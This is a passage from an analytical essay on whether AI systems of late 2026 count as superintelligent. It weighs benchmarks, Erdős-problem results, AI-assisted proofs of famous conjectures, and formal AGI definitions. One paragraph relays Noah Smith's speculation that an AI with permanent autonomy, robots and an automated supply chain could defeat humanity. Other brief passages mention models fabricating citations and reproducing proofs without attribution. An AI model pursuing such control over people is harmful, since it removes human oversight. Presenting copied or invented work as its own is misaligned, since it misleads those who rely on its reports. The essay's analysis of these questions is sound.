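| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 6% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% | 10 |

A human specialist would probably still do worse than these year-old models, because most of the questions would be outside the specialist's field. Someone who answered 3% of the questions correctly and declined the rest would score 3, but would be far more trustworthy than the models on the questions they answered. Part of being an expert is knowing the limits of your knowledge, and models were bad at this in late 2025.

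Newer models still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar ones. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but they got a whole group right only 85.8% of the time on average. That is close to the roughly 89% we'd expect from a model that gets each question right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random. Most of the wrong answers (73%) came from misreading pictures, so they are better evidence of poor vision than of missing knowledge.

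Models have also learned mainly from what people have written down, which leaves a lot out. In a later essay on his blog Noahpinion, Smith describes the German company Zeiss, which makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines. Nobody at Zeiss could write down the method, because it consists of countless small tricks, each known to a few employees, who may not notice that they use them. A model that had read every book on optics still wouldn't know how to make the mirrors. No single person at Zeiss would either, so this is another case where a team, but not an individual, can do more than the model.

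*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) attributes large models' breadth to language itself, which stores the work of many minds. Hardly anyone could invent number words, but children learn them easily once they exist. A model that learns to predict text absorbs thousands of such ready-made ideas along with the facts. If that's right, comparing a model with one person is a bit like comparing a large group with one person. People rely on inherited knowledge too, as Lupyan and colleagues point out, but a model inherits it from far more people.

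### Reading a whole literature

Reading thousands of papers quickly is useful only if the summary is right. In 2024, FutureHouse tested this with PaperQA2, a system that searches for papers, reads the relevant passages and writes an answer with citations. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, by Skarlinski and colleagues, reports the results. The test used questions whose answers appeared in the body of a biology paper but not in the abstract. PaperQA2 got about as many right as biologists with internet access did (66.0% and 67.7%). It was better at declining to answer when unsure, and the answers it did give were right 85% of the time, compared with 74% for the biologists.

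The same team had the system write encyclopedia articles about human genes. Reviewers then checked statements from these articles and from Wikipedia without knowing which was which. The cited source failed to support about 14% of the AI's statements and 25% of Wikipedia's. Many people write Wikipedia, but its articles on obscure genes get little attention, so the study didn't compare the system with a team of experts doing their best.

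BrainBench, also from 2024, tested something closer to intuition. Luo and colleagues took abstracts of recent neuroscience papers and made a second version of each with different results. Models and neuroscientists then had to pick the real one. The models averaged 81%, and the 171 neuroscientists averaged 63%. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they must have been using the background and methods to judge which result was plausible. Luo and colleagues also checked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. However, the test compared models with individual experts working from memory, whereas researchers planning an experiment can look things up and ask colleagues.

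A newer study tested AI on a task researchers want done, writing answers to open questions about their field. OpenScholar, which Asai and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, draws on 45 million open-access papers. Experts preferred its answers to those written by other experts 70% of the time when GPT-4o did the writing, and 51% of the time when a much smaller model did. GPT-4o alone won only 32% of its comparisons, and it made up most of its citations in some fields.

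So the system that beat the experts was a model plus a search engine, while the model relying only on its training lost. Longer answers also have an advantage in this kind of comparison. OpenScholar's answers were longer than the experts', and the judges liked them partly because they covered more material, which an expert with more time could also have done.

Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand mathematical problems, which have become an unplanned test of what models can find. Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website since 2023. Listing a problem as open there roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that in October 2025 mathematicians using GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems listed as open, and partial results on ten more.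 On these problems, the model was clearly more useful to mathematicians than a search engine. Keywords are of little use when the solution is in an old paper that uses different terms and never mentions Erdős.

One of Smith's readers, a theoretical physicist, had a similar experience. He asks GPT whether a concept exists in other disciplines and gets back each field's name for it, which he considers a jaw-dropping act of synthesis. This is only an anecdote, and he doesn't say how many of the matches were right, but the ten Erdős problems suggest that the ability is real.

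### Two facts that have never met

Finding that two fields have the same idea under different names is still a kind of lookup. Knowledge integration requires more than lookup, because the conclusion isn't in any of the sources.

Researchers study the simplest case with two-step questions, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model can easily answer this if it writes out its reasoning, but answering immediately, with no written steps, would mean it had combined the two facts internally.

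A model can answer a question correctly without combining facts. It might name the spouse of the singer of "Imagine" just because "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often appear near each other in its training text. To rule this out, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, trained models on facts about invented people. One document might say that a made-up man is married to a made-up woman, and another that she was born in a certain city. The researchers then asked where the man's wife was born. Models that could write out their reasoning answered correctly. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance unless the two facts had appeared together in training or in the question. In later experiments by the same group, though, models could often connect an invented fact with a real one they already knew.

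Recent models are much better at this, at least with real facts. The Tesla question comes from a set that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published in January 2026. Without written reasoning, GPT-4, from 2023, correctly answered about 10% of the two-step questions. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones. On four-step questions, every model scored close to chance.

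Another experiment scattered a single fact across many documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on statements of the distance between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code number. A person could find the city by drawing circles on a map around the known cities and seeing where they cross. The model had no map, and the researchers didn't let it reason in writing, but it could say that the city was Paris and answer questions about its food. Similarly, a model trained on the results of individual coin tosses could say whether the coin was biased. The effect was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated facts.

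It's hard to say how people compare with models. Nobody reads ten thousand distances and then answers "Paris" without stopping to think, and most people would have to look up Tesla's age. These experiments show more about how models work than about whether they outperform people.

They matter less for research than they might seem to, because AI systems that do research can write down as many steps as they need. Joining two facts is easy once both are written down. Picking the right two is harder, because a system that knows a million facts has about 500 billion pairs to choose from, and nearly all of them yield nothing useful.

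### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed a connection between two groups of medical papers that almost never cited each other. One group was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. These papers linked the condition to thick blood, sticky platelets and narrowing blood vessels. The other group reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky, and helped vessels stay open. Swanson, who had no medical training, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that it helped those whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not the others.

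Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". His method was to find one literature reporting that A affects B and another reporting that B affects C, then check whether anyone had asked if A affects C. This took him a lot of reading, but a machine that has read everything should be able to do it continuously.

In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery when, as Patel saw it, they had more or less memorised all of human knowledge. Patel argued that a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would surely notice that some drug for one disease should also work for another.

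One possible answer was that models could recall facts but couldn't reason well enough to use them. Another was that nobody had set them to work on it. In 2025 the writer Gwern Branwen suggested a third, that models lack anything like daydreaming. People keep returning to an unsolved problem in idle moments, such as in the shower, but a model does nothing between requests. On this view models might be capable of Swanson's kind of discovery, but somebody would have to pay for the hours of fruitless searching that come first.

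Events in 2026 made Patel's question out of date, at least in mathematics, though this became clear only late in the year.

### The Erdős problems

The Gemini system that Gilestro cites is Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia, which tried every Erdős problem that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. An AI checker rejected most of Aletheia's answers, leaving 212. Human mathematicians could definitely mark 200 of these as right or wrong. Of those, 137 were wrong, 50 were correct answers to a misreading of the problem, often one that made it trivial, and 13 correctly answered the intended problem.

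Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. In five cases Aletheia had pointed to the published solution, and in the other four it had worked out a solution that people later found was already published. Only four solutions seemed new, and two of those covered just part of the problem. (Gilestro's count of five comes from an earlier version of the paper.) At one point nine had seemed new, but the number kept falling as people searched further. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper turned out to answer one problem, though the paper's writers apparently hadn't noticed. Another problem was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 test used to select China's mathematical olympiad team.

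Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. None of the four new solutions would have been enough for a research paper by itself. The researchers also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training text without identifying the source. A computer can verify that a proof is correct but not that it is new.

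The situation had changed somewhat by mid-2026. The mathematician Terence Tao started a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) sorts those contributions by type.

| Type of contribution | Approximate number by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI with little human help, no similar work found | 60 |
| AI with little human help, similar work found afterwards | 25 |
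| AI with little human help, building on known work | 40 |
| People and AI together | 120 |
| AI-assisted literature search | 80 |

People working with AI were the biggest group, and simple literature searches were still common. The list of open problems was also shrinking before AI contributed much. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems went from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of those solutions were also rediscoveries. So the Erdős problems show that models can do original mathematics. Their advantage was that they could try all 700 problems, since the right expert could have done most of this mathematics in an afternoon if asked.

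To rule out rediscovery, the First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but kept private. Carolyn Johnson's *Washington Post* article *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes how 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to mark the answers of four AI systems. Between them, the systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Each problem had taken at least one specialist some work to solve, so the test compares the systems with a specialist in the relevant field, and they came fairly close.

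### The famous problems

An AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem that dates from 1939. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted the counterexample in July 2026. The conjecture is about formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication to turn one set of numbers into another. It held that if such a formula passes a certain test at every point, another formula of the same kind can always undo it.

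Once someone has a counterexample, checking it only takes calculation. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes AI as a superb search engine for things people couldn't find by hand, and suggests that explaining what it finds is the harder test. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), specialists cared most about the two-dimensional version of the problem, which the counterexample left open. The result was spectacular, but one could still argue that the model had searched well without connecting many ideas.

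On October 6 OpenAI released solutions to open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) counts 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had given its model. OpenAI described 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most did not come from searching for a single case that disproves a conjecture. By October 10 the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. A typical result took about three hours of the kind of computing that a ChatGPT subscriber can buy.

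On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Two organisations that maintain the proof-checking software Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in papers and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

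This count rebuts the complaint that the problems were obscure, since mathematicians had been writing about them for years. If thousands of papers mention a problem, many good mathematicians have tried to solve it with computers, libraries and each other's help, so the models are being compared with that whole group. Chollet suggested in March 2026 that people can get most of a machine's advantages, such as perfect recall, from tools. But mathematicians had those tools for decades without solving these problems.

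But the models had human help. People at OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. Alpöge has described how he guided the search for the Riemann proof, starting in a simpler mathematical setting and moving to one where he thought two ideas might work together. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. An expert with a model succeeded where everyone who had tried without one had failed, but we can't infer from this how Claude would have done by itself.

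Some evidence on that comes from a few months earlier, in August, when Claude was asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It couldn't, but it proved a related result along the way. The hypothesis is that the zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, and Claude proved that at least 67.2% of them do, a higher share than anyone had proved before. Scientific American reports that it tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself checking them. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product that extended mathematicians' existing ideas. This looks quite like the fruitless wandering that Branwen thought models were missing. Someone still had to start the work, but nobody told Claude to look for that particular result.

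### Inside one proof

A model could prove a new theorem without combining separate fields, through a long calculation or a clever trick within one narrow subject. We can tell whether it combined fields only if people have read and understood the proof.

The Riemann proof shows that the theorem is true, but so far we know rather little about why. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of computer code. Alpöge's attempt to turn it into ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

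The best example is a weaker result from OpenAI's October release, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, whose 199-page proof number theorists have examined in detail. The relevant zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie in a vertical strip, with horizontal positions between 0 and 1. The full hypothesis puts them exactly at ½. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a sliver at each edge of the strip, which narrows higher up. OpenAI's model proved that there are no zeros to the right of ⅞. By symmetry there are none to the left of ⅛ either, so a quarter of the strip is empty.

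The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 18 sextillion primes below a trillion trillion (10²⁴). If we ignore some smaller factors, the new result limits the error in the standard estimate of that number to about one sextillion. The full hypothesis would limit it to about a trillion.

Mathematicians had expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts. Konstantin Kakaes reports in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that the AI's proof instead relied on hidden connections between existing ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, although it also includes a new sieve, a tool for filtering out numbers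 with unwanted factors.

This was knowledge integration of a very high order. Both methods were public, and many experts knew at least one of them, but nobody had made them work together. Swanson's discovery also connected published work that nobody had put together, but he linked unrelated areas of research, while the model combined two methods from the same part of mathematics. Dunn and his colleague Maksym Radziwiłł are both number theorists, and they knew much of the material.

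Another pair of results from the October release links more distant topics. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick replaces a geometric shape with a different kind of object borrowed from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. Sauer was stunned to find it in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", as he told Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He and his co-author had already brought the trick from ergodic theory into geometry, but the model applied it to two new problems where Sauer, who knew the trick better than anyone, hadn't seen that it would work.

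People can supply the connecting idea too. A later paper, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026), says that its author had the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author improved it. Few papers are this clear about who did what. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of its proofs, so for most of the others readers can't tell how much of the connecting the model did and how much was already in the prompt.

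### Outside mathematics

Mathematics suits this kind of discovery unusually well. Nearly all the relevant knowledge is in print, and a proof doesn't need a laboratory, or patients to test it on, as Swanson's idea did. A computer can also reject bad ideas easily, which helps a lot when a system produces 650 of them.

The field that most resembles mathematics in these ways is finding security flaws in software, because a program that crashes on demand proves the flaw is real. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that AI was credited with most of the 2026 increase in reported flaws for cURL and OpenSSL, two pieces of free software that much of the internet relies on, but with only a small share for Firefox and Microsoft's products. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly than the number reported, so many of the new finds may not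 be very important. Finding a flaw also usually takes close reading of one program, not knowledge of distant fields.

In biology the successes are smaller and owe more to experiments. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it proposed experiments and used the results to propose more. The system cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Smith quotes an estimate that it tested 6,000 combinations in each round, while a human researcher might manage 20 or 30 in a good month. Much of that advantage came from the robots, so a fair comparison would be with a team of biologists using the same laboratory.

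Robin, a 2025 project from FutureHouse, comes closest to an answer in Patel's own terms. Its AI agents read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed treating it by helping certain eye cells clear away waste. They suggested drugs that might do this, people ran the laboratory tests, and the agents analysed the results and suggested more drugs. The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Patel had this kind of connection in mind, where a drug for one disease might treat another. But going from one eye disease to another is a short step by Swanson's standards, and the evidence came from cells in a dish.

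Even the mathematical results have not yet changed anything outside mathematics. When Aaronson (2026) wrote *The Mathocalypse*, he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October proofs. He expects some uses to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas in all 372 papers, unless people are content to leave the understanding to AI as well.

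## What is the case that superintelligence is already here?

Noah Smith concluded that superintelligence was here months before Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In February, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) expected humans to lose that position within a couple of years and thought they had "arguably" lost it already. By March, in an essay that Asia Times republished, he wrote that today's AI "is already superintelligent".

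He argues that models reason about as well as people do and that they are also computers. He doesn't claim that they reason better than people.

### Human-level reasoning on a computer

Smith writes that a hundred years ago, most people would probably have counted fast calculation and a good memory as intelligence. Then computers became far better than us at both, and people reserved the word for what machines still couldn't do, such as holding a conversation or recognising complicated patterns. Language models can now do those things roughly as well as people can, and they still have the computer's advantages of speed, memory and never needing to sleep.

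A system that combines comprehension with speed can do things that neither makes possible alone. Suppose a field has 5,000 papers. A search engine in 2021 could scan them all in a second but couldn't explain their findings. A biologist who spent half an hour on each would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and by the end would have forgotten much of the first hundred. A system that reads about as well as the biologist and almost as fast as the search engine can quickly explain the findings of all 5,000.

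Smith suspects that models may never get much better than people at judgement, intuition or conversation. He writes that talking to Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to get lunch. He suggests that people may already be close to the limit of what anyone can work out from very little information. That would explain why models had improved so much at mathematics and coding while chatting with them felt much the same. Smith offers this only as a possibility, and his argument does not depend on it.

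However, a mathematician with a computer also combines human reasoning with a machine's speed and memory. Smith mentions the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In the 1970s mathematicians reduced the problem to a very large number of cases and had a computer check them, which no person could have done unaided. If this combination is enough for superintelligence, then superintelligence seems to have arrived about fifty years ago.

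The best reply is that those mathematicians still thought at human speed. The computer could check cases quickly, but only after a person had decided which cases to check. In a language model, the reasoning itself runs quickly, and anyone with enough computing power can run a thousand copies. This difference is real, but it makes the reasoning faster and more plentiful without improving its quality.

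### Chimpanzees, rabbits and uneven minds

Smith accepts that AI's abilities are jagged and that people still do some things better, but he argues that human abilities are jagged too. He writes that chimpanzees are better than people at game theory and have better working memory, and that his pet rabbit can tell sounds apart much more finely than he can. Nobody concludes from this that humans aren't truly intelligent.

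The animal examples are weaker than Smith thinks. People who practised the task that made the chimpanzee Ayumu famous did as well as he did, and playing close to equilibrium in a guessing game doesn't require better reasoning about an opponent. The rabbit's advantage, if it has one, is its hearing. Animals beat people at very few mental tasks, and none of those tasks matters much to us. Smith himself listed poor long-term memory and an inability to learn on the fly among AI's weaknesses in February.

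Better examples would still show only that an uneven mind can be intelligent, which many people who reject Smith's conclusion would accept. To count as "superintelligent", AI would have to be to us roughly what we are to chimpanzees, and the analogy can't show whether it is. Smith thinks the computers of 2021 were too narrow to count as intelligent, despite their superhuman memory and speed, so he agrees that some gaps are big enough to disqualify a machine. He and his critics disagree about whether the gaps that remain are big enough to do so.

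We can judge a gap in ability by what it prevents. Humans hear worse than rabbits, but we can still keep rabbits and build microphones that pick up what our ears miss. AI would need much more to take control of the Earth. Smith lists permanent autonomy, long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI, and he bets that an AI with all of these could defeat us today. But our weaknesses compared with chimpanzees seem trivial largely because humans run the planet despite them, and AI does not run the planet.

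The analogy better supports another of his points. Humans took over the planet without being best at everything, so an AI wouldn't need to be best at everything either.

### Smarter than whom, and at what?

Others have made similar claims, but they often mean something narrower. In 2025 the *Financial Times* asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether he felt threatened by a world in which humans were no longer the smartest. According to *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Altman asked whether the interviewer felt smarter than o3, then a new OpenAI model. Altman said he didn't think he was smarter than o3 himself, and that this didn't worry him at all.

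This was a remark about himself and one model. When Altman writes about superintelligence, he puts it in the future. *Sam Altman says superintelligence is near* quotes him on turning OpenAI's aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", which suggests he didn't think the company had already built it. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, he and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta expect it in the coming years.

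Huxiu also reports that the well-known economist Tyler Cowen has said the top models are better economists than he is. This is a striking claim, but it covers only one field.

In *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, the programmer George Hotz (geohot, 2026) names three things that the latest models do better than he can. GPT-6.2 Astra often writes better short pieces of code. Google's Gemini 4 Neon is better at writing the small programs that run on graphics chips. Claude Fable 5.2, in charge of a team of other models, built server software that performed better than anything he could have written in the same time. His title makes a general claim, but all three examples come from programming, his own speciality. He expects it will be another year or two before a model running on his own machines is clearly smarter than he is.

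The investor Clifford Sosin proposes talking to Claude Fable 5 for an hour, then to your ten smartest friends, and asking yourself which of them is smarter. Most people would probably find that the model knows more and answers faster. But an hour of conversation suits the model, which can switch to any subject and never has to remember the conversation a month later. If you gave the model and each friend a new job for three months, the friends would learn it as they worked. Sosin thinks superintelligence has arrived and turned out to be incremental, with no sudden leap beyond our understanding.

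Some of the people making these claims have money at stake. Altman's company sells models, and saying they are smarter than its chief executive is good advertising. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* argues that using the word doesn't make it accurate. But commercial interests can also favour saying that superintelligence isn't here yet, because a company raising money for its next model has a reason to say that the best is still to come.

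OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), who mention these reports in *A Definition of AGI*, object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can make billions without being intelligent.

Not everyone with inside knowledge says superintelligence is already here. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, is much more alarmed than Smith or Sosin, but in the CBS News headline, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, that is still in the future.

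### Speed, numbers and quality

Smith's argument relies heavily on speed, and Bostrom's 2014 book treats speed as one of three ways to be superintelligent.

His example is a simulated human brain running ten thousand times faster than a real one, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Today's models read that quickly and can write something as long as a thesis in much less than an afternoon. But a speed superintelligence must do *everything* a human mind can do, including getting better at a job over several months.

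A group of smaller minds counts as a collective superintelligence only if it vastly outperforms every existing thinking system, including companies and the scientific community, in many very general fields. Groups do best on work they can divide into parts, such as checking a thousand separate cases. Copies of a model make a promising group because they are easy to add and all start with the same knowledge, although sharing that knowledge also means they may all make the same mistake.

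What Bostrom calls a quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than chimpanzees. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster still wouldn't draft a contract, and adding more chimpanzees wouldn't help.

Breadth of knowledge is closest to the collective form of superintelligence, because a model that can discuss law, chemistry and Portuguese grammar resembles a committee of specialists more than one very clever person. But humanity already has such specialists, and Bostrom's standard requires vastly outperforming them as a group, not just having broader knowledge than any one of them.

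Breadth of knowledge could also lead to quality superintelligence, if it let a model make connections between fields that people in practice can't. One of Smith's readers, who studied number theory, gives Fermat's Last Theorem as an example in a comment that Asia Times reprinted. Andrew Wiles did the hard work of the proof, but it depended on Gerhard Frey noticing a link between the theorem and a distant part of mathematics. Such links are rare and valuable, and mathematicians who specialise in tiny subfields easily miss them. A model with knowledge of all the subfields might find more of them.

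The best evidence that this happens is OpenAI's October proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which combined two known methods. Even so, it's hard to tell quality from speed and numbers by looking at results. Claude went through hundreds of failed ideas to get its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in August, three months before the full proof. A fairly good mathematician with plenty of assistants and several centuries might have found the same result. To isolate quality, we would have to compare a person and a model after about the same amount of thinking, and it isn't clear how to measure that.

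The fact that people struggle to follow a result doesn't settle the question either. LifeArchitect.ai reports that after the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared, Tao published a 125-page conversation with ChatGPT about it. This shows that one of the world's best mathematicians found a model useful for understanding the counterexample, but not that he needed one.

### A grid for breadth and performance

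Smith runs together how many things a system can do and how well it does them. Google DeepMind researchers separated the two in 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system's performance on five levels and also classify it as narrow or general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. These were their examples in 2023, using the name they later gave to the fourth level:

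| Level | Performs as well as | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | An unskilled person, or slightly better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | The median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | The top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | The top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

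A general system at the fifth level would be an artificial superintelligence. From the second level up, systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English writing is judged only against that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

Agüera y Arcas thought AGI had arrived because models were so general. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial, but they object that a system that does mathematics unreliably doesn't yet perform well enough. They put the models he had in mind in the general column of their grid, but at the lowest level.

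A general system's level is the lowest performance it reaches on *most* tasks. The researchers decline to say what percentage of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, since people aren't consistent across all tasks either.

People who agree on a system's test results can still put it at opposite ends of the scale, depending on what percentage of tasks they count as "most." Suppose a system outperforms everyone at 60 tasks out of 100, matches the top 10% of skilled adults at another 25, and is no better than an unskilled person at the last 15. If "most" means half the tasks, the system is a superintelligence. If it means 80%, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means 90%, the system is an Emerging AGI, the same level as ChatGPT in 2023.

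Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) offer five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their criticism that Morris and colleagues classified systems only as "narrow" or "general". With more levels, we could call the imaginary system superhuman at many things and weak at several others, without having to choose between those two labels.

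The best models of late 2026 look rather like that system. They have solved mathematics problems that no expert could solve. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which tests long healthcare tasks such as pharmacy and compliance work, Claude Opus 5.5 has the best listed score, 48.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1 gets 31.2%. The model has to work out for itself exactly what to do, as an employee would. We can't convert 48.3% into one of the levels without scores from healthcare workers. Surge AI sells training data to AI companies, so it has some interest in showing that models have more to learn.

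Other results suggest some of the gaps are closing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which a model must measure how an unknown material conducts heat. The model gets a computer simulator and can design four more experiments, but nobody tells it that the simulator may be wrong. When the simulator leaves out some of the physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are reliable at their default settings. Noticing that a tool is giving wrong results is close to what Morris and colleagues call a metacognitive skill, one that involves monitoring your own thinking. They consider such skills essential for generality.

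However, their grid has never had an agreed set of tasks. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing ten mental faculties and comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They say existing benchmarks aren't good enough for this, with large gaps for learning, attention, metacognition and social understanding. The profiles they show are of imaginary systems. Even a system that beat 99% of the sample at everything might not be superintelligent, because a sample of a thousand ordinary adults is unlikely to include anyone as good at mathematics as Terence Tao.

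### The ten-part profile

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores AI systems against that standard. It divides thinking into ten abilities, following a standard psychological theory that grew partly out of Cattell's work on fluid and crystallized intelligence. Each ability is worth ten points, so a score of 100 means AGI.

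| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no scores later than GPT-5's, so the total is out of date. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 to about 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and better models have come out since. But we can't work out from an index of benchmark results how many of the missing 43 points those models would gain.

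A few months after Altman said he considered o3 smarter than himself, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 57 out of 100 on a test that a well-educated adult should pass. He and Hendrycks and colleagues could both be right, because the test gives no credit for knowing more than an educated adult. A model that was expert in every subject would still get only ten points for knowledge. The score therefore can't confirm or refute Smith's claim about expertise, but it does show that GPT-5 lacks abilities that his argument leaves out.

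GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories. Tests of this ability include recalling the gist of a story after a delay and continuing to apply a user's correction without a reminder. Models often get around the problem by rereading long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning the use of one strength to hide a weakness, and argue that it fails on work that takes days or weeks.

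Burnell and colleagues would count at least some of these workarounds, because they want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools. They admit this is awkward, since we don't usually say that people become more intelligent when we hand them a calculator. If notes and search tools count as part of the system, the AI of late 2026 has a memory of a sort and is closer to Smith's ideal combination. Otherwise, the combination lacks something that every healthy adult has.

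*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects that because the total is an average, great strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and point out that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia. But scoring each model by its weakest ability would hide real progress, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend looking at a model's scores across all the abilities.

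The ten abilities do have an advantage over a list that someone writes after seeing what models can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that psychologists had already worked out the categories, so nobody can quietly drop one when a model does badly at it.

### The models of late 2026 against each definition

A score of 100 on that profile would mean human-level AI, not superintelligence, so the table leaves it out.

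| Definition | What it requires | Met? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities | Not met | None of six leading models met Epoch's standard for an employee |
| Bostrom (2014) | Greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest | Not met | Models are far ahead in breadth of knowledge and parts of mathematics, but unreliable at long office and healthcare tasks |
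| Bostrom's speed form | Does everything a human mind can do, much faster | Not met | They read, code and write proofs much faster, but nobody has shown that they can learn a job over months as people do |
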